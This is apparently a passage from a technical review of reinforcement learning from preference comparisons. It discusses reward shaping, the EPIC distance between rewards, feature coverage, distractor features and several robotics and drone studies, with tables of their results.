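*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) included the zero-reward baseline. The paper is about active learning, in which the system selects the comparisons predicted to be most informative. The experiments used 12 offline tasks, including running robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each reward model started with a handful of labelled pairs and then received only 60 more. A program labelled the pairs by choosing between clips with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

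Zhou and Biyik then trained policies on each learned reward, on the benchmark reward and on a reward of zero, with five runs each. Averaged over the tasks, the policies from actively learned rewards did as well as those from the benchmark reward or slightly worse. On most tasks, the benchmark reward gave the best results and the zero reward the worst, so the reward did affect performance. They also normalised the rewards before training, which removes the differences in scale that make the 2017 gain hard to interpret.

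The study compared five ways of representing uncertainty about the reward. The resulting reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted new comparisons, but the policies trained with them were about equally good. Zhou and Biyik note that other researchers have seen the same weak connection between prediction accuracy and policy quality in robot control and language modelling. A reward model that better predicts a labeller's choices is therefore not necessarily easier to learn from.

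These results show that learning a reward can reduce performance only slightly, even with very few labels. They are less informative about shaping, because a well-shaped reward helps largely by directing exploration, and an offline agent doesn't explore. Shaping could still help an offline agent estimate long-run value faster, but much of that advantage would probably be gone after a million updates.

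### Exact and learned preferences in long tasks

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* to compare algorithms, so it does not provide the missing test of learning speed. They trained simulated robots in episodes of up to 2,048 steps, with and without learned preference models, and measured the area under the learning curve over ten runs.

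In the main experiment, the agent receives exact preferences, calculated as the difference in benchmark reward between two steps, so no model is learned from labels. One version of the algorithm proposed by Colaço Carr and colleagues learned significantly faster than an older preference-based algorithm on seven of eleven standard robot tasks and significantly slower on one.

For the runs with learned models, each algorithm first attempted the task with the exact preferences, or with the benchmark reward if it was an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers saved 500 episodes from that attempt, sampled 100,000 comparisons from them and fitted three models. The algorithm then repeated the task using those models. The new algorithm again beat the older one on seven tasks and lost on one.

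The ranking of the two algorithms therefore stayed the same with learned preferences. This design would be a poor way to test whether learned preferences are faster or slower than exact ones, because the models learned from the behaviour of an agent that already had the exact preferences. They therefore started with much better data than an ordinary preference learner would have. Each algorithm also collected its own data, so the models differed between algorithms.

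One side experiment does bear on shaping. The older algorithm receives its preference signal only at the end of an episode and divides it equally among the steps. Colaço Carr and colleagues varied the number of steps over which the signal was averaged, from a single step to the whole episode. In most environments, performance fell as the averaging period grew. Averaging keeps the episode's total the same and changes only when the agent receives it, so this is fairly direct evidence that timing alone affects learning. But the signal always came from the exact preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that a learned reward would improve the timing.

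### Training a new agent on the finished reward

If a learned reward were just a better-shaped version of the benchmark reward, a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward model should do at least as well as the original agent. Ibarz and colleagues tried this in Atari games, and performance collapsed in several cases. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) looked for the cause in two simpler settings, both with synthetic labels.

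In the first setting, the cheetah robot had to run. McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of labelling, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of practice, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. With more practice, the original agent ran better, but the new agents did worse.

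The labelled clips may explain this. An agent that practised longer soon ran well, so nearly all of its clips earned a high reward, while the clips of an agent that practised less ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward models fitted to mostly good clips learned to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but learned little about how a clumsy beginner should improve. Their rewards would then be badly shaped for the behaviour a new agent starts with. This happened even though the benchmark reward is very simple, close to a weighted sum of the robot's measurements and actions.

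The other setting was a small grid world with an inner and an outer room, where the agent earned a reward for staying in the inner one. Here McKinney and colleagues computed a nearly optimal policy for each finished reward, so slow learning can't explain a failure. With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many earned close to nothing. The original agents had seldom gone into the outer room, so the labels barely constrained the reward there. The network sometimes gave an outer square a higher reward than any inner square, and the new policy then headed for it.

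Averaging five separately trained networks fixed the problem, because their errors in unfamiliar places partly cancelled out. Every new policy then did at least as well as the original agent. The original agents scored about the same with one network as with five, so their scores did not reveal the fault. Training the agent longer between labels did not make failures noticeably worse in the grid world, which suggests that failures in the two settings don't have entirely the same cause.

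McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward fails this test has learned a policy, and that the reward was only a helpful bias during training. The same distinction matters for any gain over the benchmark reward, because an agent that trains alongside its reward model receives a series of rewards, each corrected by labels on its latest behaviour. The series might guide the agent well even if the final reward alone would not.

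More varied data offer some protection. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, drew 5,000 pairs of clips from expert agents saved at many stages of their training, then froze the reward model before training any new policy. The clips covered a range of skill levels, unlike those from the well-practised cheetah.

### Telling a new shape from a new goal

Retraining shows whether a learned reward works, but a failure may come from either the reward or the learning algorithm. Researchers therefore also compare the learned reward with the benchmark reward directly. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots the two rewards against each other for each clip and treats a stronger correlation as a sign of a better learned reward. This is a sensible test of whether a method recovers the benchmark reward, but it is misleading for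 detecting shaping, because a reward can correlate badly with the benchmark reward and still have exactly the same best policies.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance between rewards, called EPIC, that ignores potential-based shaping. EPIC first converts each reward R to a standard shape:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

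Here m(s) is the average reward for a step out of state s, taken over random actions and random next states, and M is the average of m over all states. Raising the potential of s′ by 1 increases the reward for entering s′ by γ. It also reduces the reward for steps out of s′ by 1, which lowers γm(s′) by γ. These two changes cancel, and the remaining terms cancel the effect on the averages.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change ρ, so EPIC ignores scale as well.

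The effect appears in a world with two states, X and Y. The benchmark reward gives 1 for each step from X to Y. A second reward is the benchmark shaped with a potential of 0 for X and −2 for Y. A third gives 1 for every step that starts in X. There is no discounting, and all four possible steps count equally.

| Step | Benchmark reward | Shaped reward | Reward for being in X | Benchmark, standardised | Shaped, standardised | Being in X, standardised |
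|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Stay in Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The best policy under both the benchmark reward and the shaped reward is to go back and forth, earning 1 per round trip. Under the reward for being in X, the best policy is to stay there. Yet the raw correlation with the benchmark reward is −0.66 for the shaped reward and 0.58 for the reward for being in X. After standardisation, the correlations are 1 and 0 respectively, which give EPIC distances of 0 and 0.71.

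Comparing the total rewards of whole episodes doesn't solve the problem either, because shaping changes each total by an amount that depends on where the episode starts. Gleave and colleagues compared a sparse reward with a shaped version of it in a task where a point on a line has to reach the centre from random starting places. The distance between the two rewards was 0.56 when measured from episode totals and below 0.001 when measured with EPIC.

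EPIC doesn't measure whether shaping helps an agent learn. The shaped reward in the table penalizes the agent for leaving X and offsets the penalty later, which would deter a short-sighted learner, but its EPIC distance from the benchmark reward is still 0. To attribute a gain to shaping, an experimenter would need to show both that the EPIC distance is small and that a new agent learns faster on the finished reward.

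A larger distance is also hard to interpret, because EPIC measures whether two rewards agree in every environment with the same states and actions, and a benchmark is only one such environment. Gleave and colleagues describe two gridworld rewards, 0.27 apart, that favour the same route when the agent cannot slip but different routes when it can. The standardisation also requires rewards for random jumps between states, including physically impossible ones, and a reward network's output for impossible jumps may be close to arbitrary.

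EPIC can also make the opposite error and give a bad reward a small distance from the true one, if the chosen steps miss the important ones. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one everywhere except near one remote spot in a maze, where it gave a larger reward than the real goal did. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on steps from a randomly moving agent and practically 0 on steps from an expert. On steps from a mixture of the two, which visited the spot more often, the distance rose to 0.397. Agents trained on this reward scored −30.4 on the true reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. EPIC could fail to detect the spurious rewards in the outer room of the grid world in the same way.

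### How often the learned reward wins

The maze experiments of Gleave and colleagues contain one of the few clear cases of a learned reward producing better agents than the true reward it was learned from. They trained nine agents from scratch on each reward to move a point round a wall to a goal. In the original maze, agents trained on a reward learned from synthetic preferences averaged −5.57 on the true reward, slightly worse than the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward. When the wall was moved, agents trained on the same learned reward averaged −5.04, and those trained on the true reward averaged −6.59. The learned reward's EPIC distance from the true one was between 0.06 and 0.10, depending on the steps used, so the standardised rewards had a correlation of at least 0.98. Since the two goals were nearly the same, the better score in the altered maze must come from the learned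 reward's shape or scale, or from luck.

Wins of this kind are uncommon, as the main comparisons of final scores show.

| Experiment | Final score compared with training on the benchmark reward |
|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, eight robot tasks | Slightly better with 1,400 labels |
| Christiano and colleagues, seven Atari games | Close at best, and clearly worse in several games |
| Ibarz and colleagues, nine Atari games | Better in two, worse in seven |
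| Gleave and colleagues, two mazes | Slightly worse in one, better in the other |
| Zhou and Biyik, 12 offline tasks | Equal or slightly worse on average |

Ibarz and colleagues' learned reward won in two Atari games, but recordings of a human player probably account for one of those wins. A learned reward therefore usually does about as well as the reward used to generate its labels, or worse, and only occasionally does better. The wins are too scattered to suggest that fitting a network to comparisons reliably improves a reward's shape.

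There is less evidence about learning speed. In the 2017 experiments, agents trained on synthetic labels learned more slowly in two Atari games than agents trained on the game score, though they eventually caught up. The closest evidence to the contrary is the slight gain on the robots. Agents did learn faster in the regret-labelled gridworlds, but the program that generated those labels had built the shaping into them.

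Most of these tests left the learned reward little room to help, since the benchmark reward was already dense or the agent couldn't explore. A sparse success signal would be a better test. Zhou and Biyik came close to this with recordings of real robot arms, where the only label was that a successful attempt beats a failed one. Comparisons of whole attempts leave the potential undetermined. They measured how well the reward models predicted further comparisons, but did not use the models to train a robot.

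## Experiments that add, remove or hide features

An experimenter can test feature coverage by changing only which features a reward model receives. This works even with synthetic labels. If the experimenter hides a feature that the labels depend on, the drop in performance shows how much covering that feature helps. Adding features that don't affect the labels shows how much unnecessary features hurt performance.

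### Accurate rewards, poor policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports both kinds of change on three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. A program compared whole runs by their benchmark reward. The runs came from an expert policy that acted at random between 0% and 100% of the time, so they ranged from excellent to very poor. Comparing every pair among 324 runs gave 52,326 labels, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used at most 1,400 for a robot task.

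In the main experiment, the reward model received all the information needed to compute the benchmark reward. It predicted unseen comparisons very accurately, but the policies were poor.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, benchmark reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

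The success rates are averages of three runs. Each learned reward gave the poor policy trained on it a higher score than the good policy trained on the benchmark reward. In Reacher, the poor policy scored 45.0 and the good policy scored 3.4. The agents therefore failed because the learned rewards favoured the wrong behaviour, not because the reinforcement learning algorithm optimised them badly.

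Nothing was missing from the reward model's input, so a lack of coverage can't explain these failures. More labels helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326, but hardly helped in the other two tasks. The high accuracy was misleading because the unseen comparisons came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training data. Tien and colleagues also tried the simulated cheetah, whose benchmark reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. The larger datasets there produced a reward that ranked the policies roughly correctly, so the problem is probably worse when the true reward is more complicated.

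### How a correlated feature replaces the right one

The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. The benchmark reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the joints, but the reward model also received the joints' speeds. In the labelled runs, higher speeds were correlated with slightly higher benchmark rewards, and the model learned to reward speed a little.

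A small error like this hardly affects comparisons but can dominate training. Suppose the learned reward for each step is minus the distance to the target plus 0.01 times the speed. If distances in the labelled runs typically differ by 1 and speeds by 5, speed changes the comparison by only 0.05, and the model nearly always picks the right run. But an agent that learns to spin at a speed of 500 gets an extra 5 per step, which could easily outweigh the penalty for missing the target. The labels don't discourage this because no labelled run contains such speeds.

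A feature that does matter can cause the same trouble if the model learns it in the wrong form. In Feeding, the benchmark reward penalizes the distance between spoon and mouth in any direction. Nearly all the labelled runs approached the mouth from the front, where the distance shrinks as the spoon moves forward. The model learned to reward forward movement, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. This is a weighting error, specifically in the functional form, caused by too little variation in the data.

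Tien and colleagues tried penalizing the agent for behaving unlike the labelled runs. Performance got worse, apparently because the agent exploited errors in the network that measured similarity. They also tried labelling the agent's newest behaviour, adding ten runs in each of 50 rounds. The reward models still predicted comparisons well, but the policies were still poor. This result is discouraging because fresh labels should in principle supply the missing variation, as they did for Pong in 2017, though the researchers describe the test as preliminary.

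### Distractors, network size and labelling errors

Joint speed is a distractor, a feature that the reward model receives but the true reward ignores. Removing all distractors from Reacher greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers put more of them back. Accuracy on unseen comparisons changed only slightly. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the main error concerned the spoon's position, which the true reward uses.

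Larger reward networks did not reliably solve the problem. Performance rose steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the same number of labels, it rose and then fell below that of the smallest network. The extra capacity seems to have gone into matching the labelled runs more exactly. In one comparison using the EPIC distance, which ignores potential-based shaping, a larger network's reward was closer than a smaller one's to the benchmark reward on the labelled runs (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the behaviour that appeared in training (0.71 against 0.60).

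The researchers also simulated several kinds of imperfect labeller, including one who chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities and one who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policies got much worse while accuracy stayed high. The Bradley-Terry labeller was wrong on fewer than 3% of pairs, and adding more of its labels seemed to make performance worse instead of averaging out the errors. Errors and distractors together hurt performance more than either alone. In one case, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than one with 98.5%. The size of each effect is uncertain because there were only three runs per setting, but accuracy on familiar comparisons is clearly a poor predictor of how good the final policy will be.

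### Hiding a feature that matters

The most direct test of coverage used the Feeding task. The program still judged runs partly by whether food reached the person's mouth, but the reward model received no information about the food. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model received that information.

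An agent trained on the benchmark reward couldn't observe the food either, yet it succeeded 99% of the time. A policy can learn to hold a spoon level without seeing what is on it, as long as the reward changes when food falls. Success therefore dropped because the learned reward couldn't respond to the food. The 97% success rate is puzzling because the rate in the main experiment was 60%. A difference in set-up probably explains that gap, but the fall to 4% is far too large to explain that way.

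A hand-designed reward that omits a feature can do damage more gradually. *Explore 3D Dance Generation via Reward Model from Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that learned to dance to music, first by imitating recorded dancers and then by reinforcement learning. A hand-designed reward from earlier work measured only whether movements fell on the beat and whether the upper and lower body were oriented consistently. As the program trained on this reward, its beat score rose from 0.222 to 0.244, but one measure of distance from human dancing rose from 9.95 to 24.58, and a measure of variety fell from 6.22 to 3.56. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict this pattern, in which an agent improves the attributes included in its reward by sacrificing the omitted ones.

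With a learned reward, the distance fell to 8.94 and variety rose to 6.49, while the beat score hardly changed. The learned reward came only at the end of each dance, so more frequent guidance doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers ranked the dances without human judges, by adding random movements to the imitating program's dances and assuming that more randomness made a dance worse. The reward model therefore probably learned something like resemblance to the recorded dancers, which the distance also measures. The study shows that a broader reward can avoid the harm done by a narrow one, but not that people would prefer the result.

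### A feature the network could have worked out

A reward model can fail even when it receives the right measurements. In Itch Scratching, the benchmark reward counts a scratch only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received all the measurements needed to check these conditions, but it still failed to learn scratching, even with more labels, a larger network, no distractors and no labelling errors.

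Tien and colleagues then added a single input that indicated whether a scratch had taken place, and performance improved drastically. They suspect that the network had relied on simple correlations involving a few measurements, which are easier to learn than a rule that combines many. So a reward model with camera images as input may cover every visible feature in principle but never learn the ones that people care about. The gain also depended on someone knowing which feature to add, and designing a good reward by hand takes much the same knowledge.

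### Features and shape in one experiment

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, varied both the features and the shape of a learned reward. A simulated four-legged robot had to follow speed commands on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. GPT-5-mini, a language model, provided all the labels. It read six moments from each run as lists of numbers and judged each pair of runs separately for velocity (how closely the robot followed its commands), stability (steady height and little rocking) and smoothness (small changes in the joint commands and few stumbles). A network with three outputs learned a score for each. The researchers then summed the scores, using hand-chosen weights of 1.5 for velocity, 1.0 for stability, and 0.1 or 0.25 for smoothness, depending on the terrain.

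The instructions to the language model also contained a fair amount of hand design, such as an ideal height of 0.34 metres for the robot's body and a rule to weigh linear speed three times as heavily as turning. Separate questions did make the labels more accurate. With one overall judgement, the labels matched a tuned expert reward on 63% of pairs. With separate questions and repeated votes, they matched the corresponding parts of that reward on 88% of pairs for velocity, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness.

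The researchers tested each score's contribution by training the robot on every subset of the scores, with three runs per subset, and measuring the results by the expert reward.

| Scores in the reward | Result on the expert reward |
|---|---|
| Velocity | Near zero |
| Stability | Slightly better than velocity, but still very low |
| Smoothness | Some learning, levelling off low |
| Velocity and stability | No real improvement |
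| Stability and smoothness | Faster than smoothness alone, with a similar final level |
| Velocity and smoothness | Faster and higher than smoothness alone |
| All three | Nearly twice the best pair |

A robot trained only on velocity didn't learn to walk at all. If the other two scores had only added coverage, it should have followed its commands, but in a jerky and unstable way. They therefore seem to have made walking easier to learn as well, so an experiment that adds features can also produce a shaping effect. Label quality may also have mattered, since smoothness helped most and had by far the most accurate labels.

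The researchers tested shape separately. They didn't use the combined score σ of a state as the reward. They rewarded the change in score, σ(s′) − σ(s), which they call a potential difference. This looks as if it should cancel out over a run and leave the agent with nothing to maximise, but the agent discounts later rewards with γ = 0.99, and the change can be split as follows:

σ(s′) − σ(s) = 0.01 σ(s′) + [0.99 σ(s′) − σ(s)].

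The part in brackets is potential-based shaping with σ as the potential. The remainder is the plain score of the new state, scaled down. In a task that never ends, rewarding the change and rewarding the plain score therefore lead to the same best policies. Both versions use the same features, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the reward's shape.

Rewarding the plain score instead of changes in the score made learning much slower and final performance much worse on all four terrains. Better guidance may be only part of the reason. If falling ends the episode and most scores happen to be negative, an agent rewarded with the plain score does best to fall at once. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their robot tasks for this reason. Rewarding changes avoids the problem because adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the changes, and a robot that falls ends up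 with the low score of its fallen state.

Both the features and the shape had large effects, and neither was enough alone. The robot did badly with all three scores but no potential difference, and it learned almost nothing with the potential difference but only velocity and stability. Chen and colleagues show most of these results as learning curves, so the effects can't be ranked precisely. They also didn't train on the subsets of scores without the potential difference. Using the potential difference helped only when the underlying score was good. When they applied it to a reward written by a language model, and to one learned from single overall judgements, training often stalled early or became unstable.

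### The comparison with a tuned expert reward

On all four terrains, the robot trained on the full learned reward tracked speed as well as or better than one trained on the expert reward, averaged over five runs. But speed tracking accounts for only two of the expert reward's ten terms. The others include penalties for joint torque, rapid joint acceleration and collisions. A robot trained on the expert reward may reasonably give up some accuracy in speed to reduce these penalties, and the study doesn't report whether the other robot did worse on them. The better tracking could therefore come from a different weighting of speed against the other terms.

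The learned reward also kept the robot's body closer to its ideal height. This gain probably did come from feature coverage, because the expert reward has no term for height, while the instructions for judging stability put height first. But the language model had the ideal height only because the researchers supplied it, and they could have added a height term to the expert reward in a line of code.

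### Asking which features mattered

An ordinary comparison shows which option a person prefers but not why. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also asked which option was better on each feature and which features had mattered to the choice. They assumed that any feature the person didn't mention was irrelevant to that choice, so swapping its values between the two options would not change the answer.

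Suppose a person prefers a clip of a robot moving fast and smoothly to one of it moving slowly and jerkily, and says that only speed mattered. Swapping smoothness between the clips gives a new pair, one fast and jerky and the other slow and smooth, and the person should still prefer the fast one. Adding this pair to the data breaks the correlation between speed and smoothness without asking the person another question. If the options differ in k features that the person didn't mention, one answer yields 2ᵏ comparisons, including the original, so five such features give 32.

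The tests used simple one-off choices between mushrooms with six features and between flights with eight. In both tasks, the additional answers reduced the number of comparisons needed to learn an accurate reward. In the mushroom task, the reduction was largest when only one of the six features mattered. The results appear only as curves, without exact figures for the reduction. None of the tests trained an agent on a task with more than one step.

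Peng and colleagues also recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question, and again the added information helped. People who described the important features did not take significantly longer overall than people who gave only plain comparisons, although a study with groups this small could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers had told participants which features to value and how much, so the study shows that people can report priorities they were given, but not that they can identify the reasons for their own preferences, which is harder.

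### Stated reasons when the features have no names

Swapping features requires a list of them, which a network that takes raw measurements or images as input doesn't have. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, instead used reasons stated in ordinary language. In their first set of tasks, a simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. A program chose the run in which the arm handled the larger cube and gave the cube's size as the reason.

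The method represents each run as a vector φ and the reason as a vector ψ, which comes from a language model. It then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ = [(φ·ψ) / (ψ·ψ)] ψ + remainder.

Each part contributes to the reward. The fitting procedure pushes the part along ψ to explain the person's choice, and the stricter of its two versions also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both runs. If the network represents colour in the remainder, colour then can't explain the choice. The network could still represent colour along ψ, but this would give wrong answers in some tasks, because the same reason applies to tasks with opposite colours.

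The researchers then swapped the colours and tested how well the rewards predicted new comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons per task, the stricter version raised accuracy from 60% to 82% when the robot had to pick up a cube, and from 82% to 94% when it had to place one in a bin. Reasons cut the number of comparisons needed by more than nine-tenths on the picking task, where 200 comparisons with reasons gave 73% accuracy and 2,000 without gave 69%. They cut it by at least three-quarters on the placing task, where 500 with reasons gave 85% and 2,000 without gave 77%.

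Giving reasons for only a quarter of the pairs worked nearly as well, with accuracies of 78% and 94%. How the model used the reasons mattered more than how many pairs had them. A simpler method that received the same reasons but treated them as an extra target to fit scored only 62% and 80%. But when the researchers trained on four tasks together, the stricter version did slightly worse on the cube-pulling task than training on comparisons alone.

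Hwang and colleagues also used the rewards to train policies from recorded behaviour. Adding reasons made the policies succeed more often when the colours were swapped, and up to twice as often on a new task for which the reward model had no comparisons. On the new tasks, the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons correlated strongly with how often the policy succeeded (0.92). Zhou and Biyik had found only a weak connection, but they measured accuracy on ordinary comparisons. Accuracy seems more informative when the test breaks the correlations in the training data. Hwang and colleagues used simulated robots and reasons that a program generated from the true reward, and people's reasons will be less reliable.

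### Free-form criteria on a real robot

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used human preferences and a real robot arm. Annotators compared pairs of videos on several criteria, such as speed, carefulness or the quality of a fold. The researchers fixed the criteria in advance for most tasks, but annotators wrote their own for a task in which the robot put toast on a plate. They used 41 different labels for six broad topics that included hygiene. They compared 295 pairs of toast videos and gave 1,477 answers. Each answer took roughly half as long as a single overall judgement, because annotators could give several answers after watching two videos once.

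The researchers also trained reward models on overall judgements, once with the same number of video pairs and once with roughly the same number of answers. The table gives the robot's success rates over 20 attempts per task and method.

| Task | Overall judgements, same number of pairs | Overall judgements, similar number of answers | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 64% | 77% | 94% |
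| Plating toast | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 33% | 34% | 75% |

Collecting about five times as many overall judgements barely raised the average, so more judgements within that range could not replace the separate criteria. The cube task exaggerates the difference because it tested whether an operator could choose among three bowls after training, and a single score for overall quality cannot represent that choice. Without the cube task, the average was still only 39% with the larger number of overall judgements, compared with 73% with separate criteria.

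Shaping in the usual sense can't explain this gap, because the policy never used the rewards of individual steps and so their timing had no effect. It learned to reproduce recorded behaviour given each run's total score on every criterion, and the operator then specified high scores. Simple coverage doesn't fully explain the gap either, because an annotator who judges overall quality can also take hygiene into account. With a single answer, though, a clean run that drops the toast may beat or lose to a dirty but successful one, and the reward model gets no information about which feature decided the comparison.

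Scoring features separately helped in one of the simulated tasks. The recordings showed a robot putting a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When trained with separate scores for speed and peg, the robot learned to put the nut on the right peg quickly, taking about 253 steps, compared with 392 when trained with a similar number of overall judgements.

On another simulated task, however, the policy's training method mattered more than the features. Separate criteria gave 84% success and overall judgements 79%, a difference well within the uncertainty. When Torne and colleagues averaged the separate scores and used a different training method, success fell to 18%, even though the reward model had learned from the same kind of labels. Comparing two rewards can therefore be misleading if the policies use them differently.

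### When an added feature helps

In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) defined 30 candidate features for a simulated fast jet, with advice from aerospace engineers. The features included distance to another aircraft, roll, altitude and g-force. A program then labelled flights with formulas that used only some of these features. The formula for following another aircraft used three, the one for chasing it used four, and the one for landing used 13. The full list was broad enough for all three tasks, but the reward model had to learn that most of the features were irrelevant to following.

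Adding a feature can help only if people's judgements depend on it and the labels show how much, either because the feature varies independently of the others or because people state their reasons. If an irrelevant feature varies independently, the model can learn a weight near zero for it, so including it does little harm beyond requiring some extra labels.

An irrelevant feature does harm when it correlates with a relevant one in the labelled clips, and the riskiest features to add are those the agent can control and push to extremes. The Reacher arm could raise its joint speeds far beyond anything in the labelled runs, so even a tiny weight on speed ruined its policy without any change in the task. The cube-handling robot can't repaint a cube, so a reward that uses colour in place of size goes wrong only if someone changes the colours.

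Such errors are easier to catch when people can see which features a reward uses. Bewley and colleagues replaced the usual neural network with a decision tree, a set of readable rules that assign a reward based on the values of particular features. They report that the tree was competitive with neural networks in their experiments. An engineer who found a rule about joint speed in such a tree could remove that rule before training an agent.

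## Human judgements against hand-designed rewards in robotics and driving

Experimenters know which features the labels depend on when a program labels the clips, but not when people do. Researchers who use human labels often start with a case where a person prefers one clip but the other has the higher total under the hand-designed reward, and they then have to work out the cause.

### A drone that learns to loop

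In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, a 220-gram drone learns the powerloop, a series of continuous vertical loops. The hand-designed reward is dense and already guides the drone round the loop. It adds 0.5 for each unit of speed around a target circle, up to a maximum speed, and subtracts 3 for each unit of distance from the circle's plane. It also subtracts a small amount for rapid changes in the thrust and turning rates that the policy commands.

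The researchers first had a program label 1,000 pairs of 1.25-second clips with this formula. They compared a standard preference-based method with their own, REC, which allows for uncertainty in the learned reward. Five networks estimate the reward of each step. REC adds up their average estimates over a clip to get a mean m, and combines the spread of the estimates into a standard deviation s. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers clip A to clip B is then

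F((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 76%. If both standard deviations are 3, it is only 59%. REC also gives the agent a random bonus that grows with the networks' disagreement, which encourages exploration, and it regularly resets the network that predicts new labels worst.

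| Reward used in training | Average best score on the hand-designed reward | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 432.4 | 190.8 |
| Learned with REC | 382.4 | 80.8 |
| Learned with the standard method | 238.9 | 157.5 |

REC reached 88.4% of the hand-designed reward's score, and the standard method reached 55.2%. These percentages are very uncertain because there were only three runs each and the scores varied widely. REC trails the hand-designed reward by about a quarter of that reward's standard deviation, so either could be better. Even REC's lead over the standard method is only about 1.4 times its standard error. Agents often got no further than an initial half-flip, so much of the spread probably comes from whether a run happened to discover the full loop.

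The contributions of REC's parts are also unclear. Changing the preference formula raised the standard method's score to 281.0, adding the bonus lowered it to 153.9, and adding the resets raised it to 382.4. On a simulated walking task, where results varied less, REC reached 88% of the hand-designed reward's score and the standard method reached 77%. Neither task provides evidence that learning from synthetic labels improves on a dense reward.

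The researchers then replaced the program with a person, who was also the formula's designer. This person saw 1,064 pairs of clips and answered "I can't tell" for 64, which the system replaced. Labelling and training took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Of the 1,000 recorded answers, 76 were ties. The designer and the formula chose the same clip in 561 of the other 924 pairs, or 60.7%, where chance would have given about 50%.

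The drone trained on these labels flew the powerloop in simulation and in reality, as did the drones trained in the other three ways. The researchers also trained a drone to fly a vertical figure of eight using only human labels instead of a formula, without changing any settings. But they did not ask people to compare the finished flights blind. The study therefore shows that the designer's judgements of clips differed from the formula's, but not whether the designer's labels produced better flying.

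### Why the designer disagreed with the formula

The researchers conclude that the formula misses qualities such as smoothness, timing and visual impression, which observers judge as a whole and are hard to express as a reward for single steps. They rule out inexperience because the labeller knew the task well. This coverage explanation is plausible, since the formula has no separate term for qualities such as the roundness of a loop.

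A difference in weighting could produce the same disagreement. The formula already penalises jerky commands, but the weights are only 0.008 for turning rates and 0.0001 for thrust. Perhaps the designer cared more about smoothness when watching flights than when choosing the weights.

Another possibility is that people consider what will happen after the clip ends. A 1.25-second clip may show only part of a loop, and the formula adds up only the rewards within the clip. A person may prefer a slower drone that is well placed to complete the loop to a faster one that is about to lose control. That would be the regret-based judgement that Knox and colleagues describe, and it would make the labels a source of shaping.

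Labelling errors probably account for some of the disagreement but not all of it. If the formula matched the designer's preferences exactly and every disagreement were a random error, the designer would have mislabelled 39.3% of pairs and would have given the same answer to a repeated pair only 52% of the time. A drone could hardly have learned to loop from labels that random. However, the system chose many of the pairs because its reward networks gave conflicting predictions for them, and such clips are often nearly equal in quality. The designer's choices would probably have matched the formula more often on randomly chosen pairs.

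The camera view also affects the judgements. The researchers acknowledge that a labeller can see the drone's path but not its turning rates or energy use, and that a flight looks different from another angle. The labeller may not have been able to see some of the jerky commands that the formula penalised. With only one labeller, nobody can tell whether the preferences reflect personal taste or qualities that most observers would value.

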